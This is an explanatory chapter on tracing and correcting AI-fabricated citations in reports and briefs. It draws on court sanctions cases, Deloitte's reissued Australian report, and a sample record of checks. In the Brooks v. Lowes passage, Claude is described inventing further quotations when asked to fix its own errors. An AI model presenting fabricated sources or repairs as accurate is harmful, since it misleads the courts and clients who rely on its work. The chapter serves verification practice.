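A firm that checks selectively will sometimes learn of an error after a document has gone out. Suppose that a month after the hospital group receives the consultant's report, a manager looks up Hartley and Moss (2023) and finds nothing. If the consultant just deleted the invented reference and sent a new file, the report would still contain the £5.4 million estimate, but with no visible source.

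The consultant should instead start with whatever depended on the reference. The two readmission rates came from it, the 15% came from those rates, and the saving came from the 15%. The saving may also appear in the executive summary, the board's slides and the group's budget, which the consultant can't edit.

The next step is to work out the conclusion again. Suppose the consultant finds Lind and Okafor (2016), the study of nine hospitals that gives the same two rates. Putting it in the footnote would make the citation real, but the study covers only patients aged 65 and over. If 5,000 of the client's 12,000 discharges are in that age group, the programme would avoid

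5,000 × (0.180 − 0.153) = 135

readmissions, worth £405,000 at £3,000 each. The corrected estimate for all ages was £972,000. A programme that costs £500,000 a year would pay for itself at the higher figure and lose money at the lower one, so replacing the source could reverse the recommendation.

The consultant should also recheck everything that came from the same person, tool or prompt as the invented reference, including claims the first review only sampled, and then check the team's other reports. A California immigration law firm cited an invented case, "Eduardo v. Garland", in two appeals, according to *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for the western states. Searching the firm's files for that name would have turned up the second brief.

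Finally, the consultant has to tell everyone who relied on the report which claim was wrong, how the error arose, how the conclusion has changed and what hasn't been rechecked. Adding a footnote to the report isn't enough, because someone who has already copied £5.4 million into a budget is unlikely to notice it.

### Deleted cases and surviving claims

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery in a federal trial court in Oregon, is an example of lawyers removing only the visible fault. Between January and May 2025, the plaintiffs' side filed three briefs that cited 15 non-existent cases. The briefs also attributed invented quotations to seven real cases and to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law.

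The plaintiffs filed amended briefs after the defendants asked for sanctions. According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), which quotes the court's orders, the plaintiffs removed the fake cases and quotations but kept the statements of law that had relied on them, now without citations. In one place, they removed only the quotation marks from an invented quotation from the Restatement. Thiele's *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties* (2026) describes these amendments as superficial.

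The amendments made the briefs harder to check. A judge who looked up one of the fake cases would have found that the statement beside it had no support. With the citation deleted, the judge would have had to research the law from scratch to find that out.

Judge Mark Clarke called the amendments an attempted "coverup". In December 2025, he struck the briefs, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and fined their lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, $15,500. He used a scale that Oregon's Court of Appeals had set that month, charging $500 for each of the 15 cases and $1,000 for each of eight quotations. In March 2026, he also ordered Brigandi and the plaintiffs' local lawyer to pay $94,704.38 of the defendants' legal fees.

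The plaintiffs appealed in July 2026 against later rulings in the case, and Brigandi asked the court to drop the sanctions order, saying he had never used AI. The court had found that his client probably used it to draft the briefs.

*Parade of Horribles* (2026), on the Washington State bar's blog NWSidebar, contrasts this with *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, in the same Oregon court. A law firm in that case included two fake AI-generated citations in a brief, but promptly admitted the problem and took remedial steps that satisfied the court. The firm had far fewer errors to explain than Brigandi did, so its candour may not account for the whole difference in outcome.

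Asking the same model to repair its work is also risky. A corrected passage is new text, so it needs the same checks as the original. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a law clerk found that Claude had invented quotations in a draft brief. The lawyer gave Claude the list of errors, then filed the revised draft without reading it. In a ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), the judge wrote that "Claude just made up more stuff." The judge fined the lawyer $1,000.

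After invented citations are removed, the remaining real ones also need to be rechecked. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (2026), a brief contained at least 15 invented citations. According to Vaquill, Oregon's Court of Appeals allowed a replacement brief without the false material only if the lawyer also corrected the descriptions of the five remaining cases.

### Deloitte's reissued report

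In July 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, and the Australian Financial Review raised his concerns with the department in August.

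In a letter published in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*, Deloitte explained the errors. Its staff had given AI tools the complete source list and the draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the required style. Staff had also asked the tools to shorten a summary of *Amato v. Commonwealth*, a court case about unlawful welfare debts. A busy team might consider both tasks mere formatting, even though completing a partial citation requires facts about the source, and a model can make up plausible details when those facts are missing.

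A revised version dated 26 September replaced the report. The table combines Deloitte's list of changes, from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, with details from *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

| Matter | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-existent works attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford | A dozen references | Deleted |
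| A non-existent report attributed to Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor | Two references | Deleted |
| *Amato* | An invented quotation from a misspelled judge, in paragraphs that do not exist | Quotation deleted and summary revised |
| An AI tool for analysing the system's code | Not disclosed | Disclosed in the methodology |
| Findings and recommendations | As first issued | Unchanged |

Correcting a wrong title may not be enough to fix a reference. Deloitte, for example, cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist's query, Deloitte used it to justify principles for modular software design, whereas the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. With the right title, the reference would pass a check that the source exists, but the article would still not support the claim.

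The disclosure was also incomplete. Deloitte listed the code-analysis tool, which the department had agreed to in advance, as an addition to the methodology. It did not list the tools for formatting citations and shortening the case summary, although it had told the Department of Finance that those tools caused the errors.

Deloitte had also told Finance that the client knew the cause of the errors. The client's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, disputed this, saying that Deloitte had apologized for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to AI.

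Readers of the new version learned little about what had gone wrong. The correction note, which Region quotes, mentions citations "which contained errors" but not that some of the cited works never existed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), refers to "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

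Rishniw asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back, about 22% of the contract price, arguing that it was payment for a report that met professional quality standards. CFO Dive later reported that Deloitte had refunded it.

### Whether the recommendations still stood

Deloitte said the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI system had done the core analysis and Deloitte had not disclosed this at first.

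This argument is not conclusive. The use of AI to analyse code doesn't show that the analysis was wrong, and the invented references came from different tools. Someone could test the analysis by independently examining a sample of the code.

The replacement footnotes gave Rudge better evidence. He told NDTV that Deloitte sometimes replaced a fake reference with five to eight new ones. He inferred that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. The new references might support the claim, but a writer who looks for sources only after reaching a conclusion may overlook those that contradict it.

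Even so, a badly sourced claim undermines a recommendation only if the recommendation depends on it. Deloitte's letter describes an internal review under its chief risk officer and lists edits to citations, the *Amato* summary, grammar and structure. It says the findings are unaffected but doesn't explain how anyone tested them. The Commonwealth ombudsman had separately found that hundreds of welfare payment suspensions were unlawful, which supports the report's general finding that the system had serious problems but doesn't show that each recommendation was sound. Deloitte could have answered Rudge by publishing the evidence for each recommendation and marking any recommendation that had relied on a deleted source.

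### Review policies at consulting firms

Deloitte already had a relevant policy. In its September letter to the Department of Finance, it said it had trained the team to review all AI output against source materials. It also said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

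The remedy depends on which account is correct. If staff compared every citation with its source and still missed a dozen false references, the firm needs a better method of checking. If they skipped the comparison, it needs a way to make sure they do it. A record of who had looked up each reference would have shown which happened.

In November 2025, the Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in a health workforce plan that the province had bought from Deloitte Canada for nearly C$1.6 million. The firm said it had used AI to support a small number of research citations, not to write the report, and stood by the report's recommendations. Paoli (2025) noted that there was no public information about a refund.

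In both countries, people outside the firm found the errors, and the firm defended its conclusions. When KPMG published its report on AI agents, it too already had guidelines requiring staff to verify sources. Clients should therefore ask to see evidence of the checks on their own document, because having a policy doesn't show that anyone followed it.

### How appeal courts treated the duty to verify in 2026

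Three US appeals courts set out lawyers' duties in detail during the first half of 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), dealt with a brief in a dispute over an earlier sanction. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerned a criminal sentence, and *LNU* concerned an asylum claim.

| Court | Main errors | Lawyers' explanation | Consequences |
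|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, February | 16 invented quotations and five other misstatements of law or fact | Blamed public versions of the cases, then admitted limited AI use | $2,500 fine |
| Sixth Circuit, April | Three invented quotations and two misstated rulings, all attributed to real authorities | Admitted using AI and not checking it properly | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case and referral for possible discipline |
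| Ninth Circuit, June | Two invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed real cases | Blamed typing errors and denied AI use, then conceded it was likely | $2,500 fine and six-month suspension for each of two lawyers |

All three courts held lawyers responsible for what they file, whatever tool they use. The Ninth Circuit explained that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false brief, not when they research or draft it. A competent lawyer has to read each cited authority, not just confirm that it exists and is on roughly the right subject.

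*Farris* shows why. The lawyer, Steven Howe, had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the company that owns Westlaw. Every authority in the disputed citations was real, so all of them would have passed an existence check. But his brief said that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a longer sentence, when the court had upheld that sentence. Howe had spent six hours working on the AI's draft of the main brief, so he had not simply filed it untouched.

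The errors in *Fletcher* concerned facts as well as law. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, wrote that the other side had never served a formal motion for sanctions, although it had served one. Someone had to compare the brief with the case file to find this error, because checking her citations would not have exposed it.

*LNU* is the clearest example of a replacement that failed. The lawyers asked to replace two invented cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", with real cases that have similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The court found that neither real case supported the lawyers' claims. *Udo* mentions reports on conditions in an applicant's country only once, to distinguish an earlier case. *Lai* does not mention affidavits, so the lawyers changed "affidavits" in the brief to "corroboration", but they missed a second passage that cited "Lay" after a reference to affidavits.

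The Ninth Circuit has said that a lawyer who discovers such an error must immediately tell the court and the other side what kind of error it is and how it arose. In another appeal, the lawyer Mike Singh Sethi filed a notice that described two invented cases merely as "errors" and supplied real ones. The court found this insufficient because he had not admitted that the original cases did not exist. Deloitte's correction note had the same fault, although a consulting firm has no equivalent duty to a court.

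The immigrants in *LNU* won their petition despite the brief. A reviewer who finds an invented citation should therefore mark the claim as unsupported rather than false until someone has checked it another way.

Candour may reduce a sanction but does not always prevent one. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits both said that more openness might have led to lesser sanctions. Howe was open and had no disciplinary record in 40 years, yet he lost his fee and was removed from the case. He was also working at public expense for a client who could not afford a lawyer, which the court said made the harm worse. The law firm Kegler Brown, comparing *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same spring, concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but differ over how harshly to punish lawyers who fail to do so.

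### Who is responsible when several people worked on a document

When people divide the work, each can easily assume that someone else has checked the sources. At Sethi's firm, law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments. Sethi signed the briefs, but he and his colleague William Rounds said they did not normally vet the citations. They said the firm banned generative AI and required the graduates to check their own citations. The court called any such ban irrelevant and inferred that both men knew the invented cases were not typing errors. It also held that delegating the work did not excuse Sethi.

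Supervisors can be liable for documents they did not sign. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California fined Lenden Webb mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed AI-fabricated citations. In *Couvrette*, the local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, had not written or signed the briefs, but Judge Clarke made him pay 15% of the legal fees because a local rule required him to participate meaningfully in the case. The judge added that this duty does not ordinarily include confirming the lead lawyer's citations.

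The other side's lawyers can also help catch invented cases. In a Minnesota case that Thiele describes, a lawyer admitted that he had not looked up the cases his opponent cited, some of which did not exist. The judge did not punish him but said that lawyers on both sides should do a basic check. In *LNU*, the government's brief had not flagged the invented cases either.

A consulting client is in a weaker position than a judge because it may have no opposing party to check the report and no signature rule to enforce. Its main protection is the contract. The Australian department could demand its final instalment back because payment depended on a report of professional quality. A client could go further and withhold the final payment until the firm supplies a record of its checks.

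### Which errors the rules reach

Some courts require a statement about AI, while others rely on lawyers' general duties. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule that would have made lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output for accuracy. The court received 13 comments, and many commenters objected that existing rules already required accurate filings. Elrod explains that the court decided not to adopt the rule and put a reminder on its website instead. The objection is reasonable, since a careless lawyer could sign the certificate without checking the output. But a certificate that lists specific checks might at least show the lawyer what to do.

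A notice from the Oregon Courts requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing to verify that each case exists, that each quotation appears in the cited case, and that each paraphrase of the law is objectively reasonable in light of the cited case. The first is an existence check, and the other two are parts of a support check.

The Ninth Circuit ordered Sethi's firm to include a narrower statement in every filing for two years. Its lawyers must name any AI tool they used and swear that the signing lawyer has personally reviewed the document and that all citations and quotations "refer to existing authority". A real case that does not support the claim would meet that wording, even though the court warned in the same order that misdescribed cases may prove more dangerous in the long run than invented ones. The firm's general duties still cover misdescribed cases.

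The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies existing ethics rules to AI. As Vaquill summarizes it, lawyers must understand a tool's risks or consult someone who does, and must carefully review its output to avoid making false statements to a court. Managers must set clear policies, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that people follow them.

| Rule | Invented citation | Unsupported citation | False fact | Reasoning failure |
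|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon notice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Statement required in *LNU* | Yes | Not by its wording | No | No |
| Fifth Circuit's rejected rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the duty of competence |

Reasoning failures are the hardest for a court to police. Lawyers are allowed to argue for a change in the law, and the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that some AI errors are hard to tell from poor legal reasoning. The court sanctioned clear errors, such as citing *Singh v. Gonzales* on an asylum seeker's credibility when the decision was about a late motion. None of the specific AI statements in the table clearly covers a saving calculated from the wrong total.

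In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile that lists "confabulation" as a risk, including false logic and citations that seem to justify an answer. It suggests that organizations verify sources and citations. The profile covers factual, citation and reasoning errors, but it is voluntary and does not explain how a consultant should check a particular report.

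Audit rules are a useful model for keeping records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has a documentation standard called AS 1215. Auditors must record enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The standard doesn't cover consulting reports, but a consulting firm could adopt the same test.

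### A record of each check

In *Farris*, the court asked for a copy of every cited authority and asked who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. In *Fletcher*, Hersh did not explain how she had verified her factual claims, so the court concluded that she had not verified them. According to The Texas Lawbook, a Texas lawyer who could not find four cases she had cited told a court that she had kept no record of her internet searches and could not recreate them. With a record made during the review, the lawyers could have answered these questions.

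The table shows part of a record for the revised hospital report. The names and dates are invented.

| Claim | Check | Compared with | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind and Okafor published the study in 2016 | Existence check | Publisher's record | R. Shah, 4 March | All details match |
| Readmissions fell from 18.0% to 15.3% | Support check | Page 212, whole paragraph | R. Shah, 4 March | Supported only for patients aged 65 and over at nine hospitals |
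| The client discharges 5,000 such patients a year | Comparison with independent records | Client's patient records, February version | T. Evans, 5 March | Matches |
| A readmission costs £3,000 | None | – | – | Not checked |
| The programme would save £405,000 | Recomputation | The figures above | T. Evans, 6 March | Arithmetic correct, but the cost is unchecked |

The partner most needs to see the fourth row, which a record of only completed checks would leave out. The partner can now wait for the client's accounts or tell the client that the saving is provisional.

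The third column should be specific enough for a stranger to repeat the check. "Client data" is too vague if the client has sent three versions of the file. For a support check, the reviewer should copy the supporting sentence into the record and save the page, because web pages change. Copying the sentence also makes it harder to tick the box without opening the source.

If an AI model did the check, the record should give its name and version, the prompt, the documents it received and the person who followed up on its flags. A note that says only "Checked by AI" doesn't show whether the model had the cited page or relied on its training data.

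Each row also needs a note of what depends on it, which the table omits to save space. If the client's accounts later show that a readmission costs £2,000, the consultant can trace the change from the fourth row to the saving, which falls to £270,000, and then to the recommendation and the board's slides.

The record can also be wrong, because a hurried reviewer may write "matches" after only a glance. A second person should repeat a few of the checks, chosen at random, without seeing the first results. If any result differs from the first, the firm should recheck the rest of that reviewer's entries.

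Keeping a record takes much less time than checking. At one minute per entry, recording the 90 checks in the selective plan for the 60-claim report would add an hour and a half to about 12 hours of work. A firm that doesn't have time to do this for every claim can keep full entries for those that support the recommendation and a simple list of the rest.

When someone finds an error, the reviewer should add a dated entry and leave the old one in place. For Hartley and Moss, the new entry would record who discovered that the study did not exist, which figures were based on it, what replaced them and when the hospital group learned of the change.
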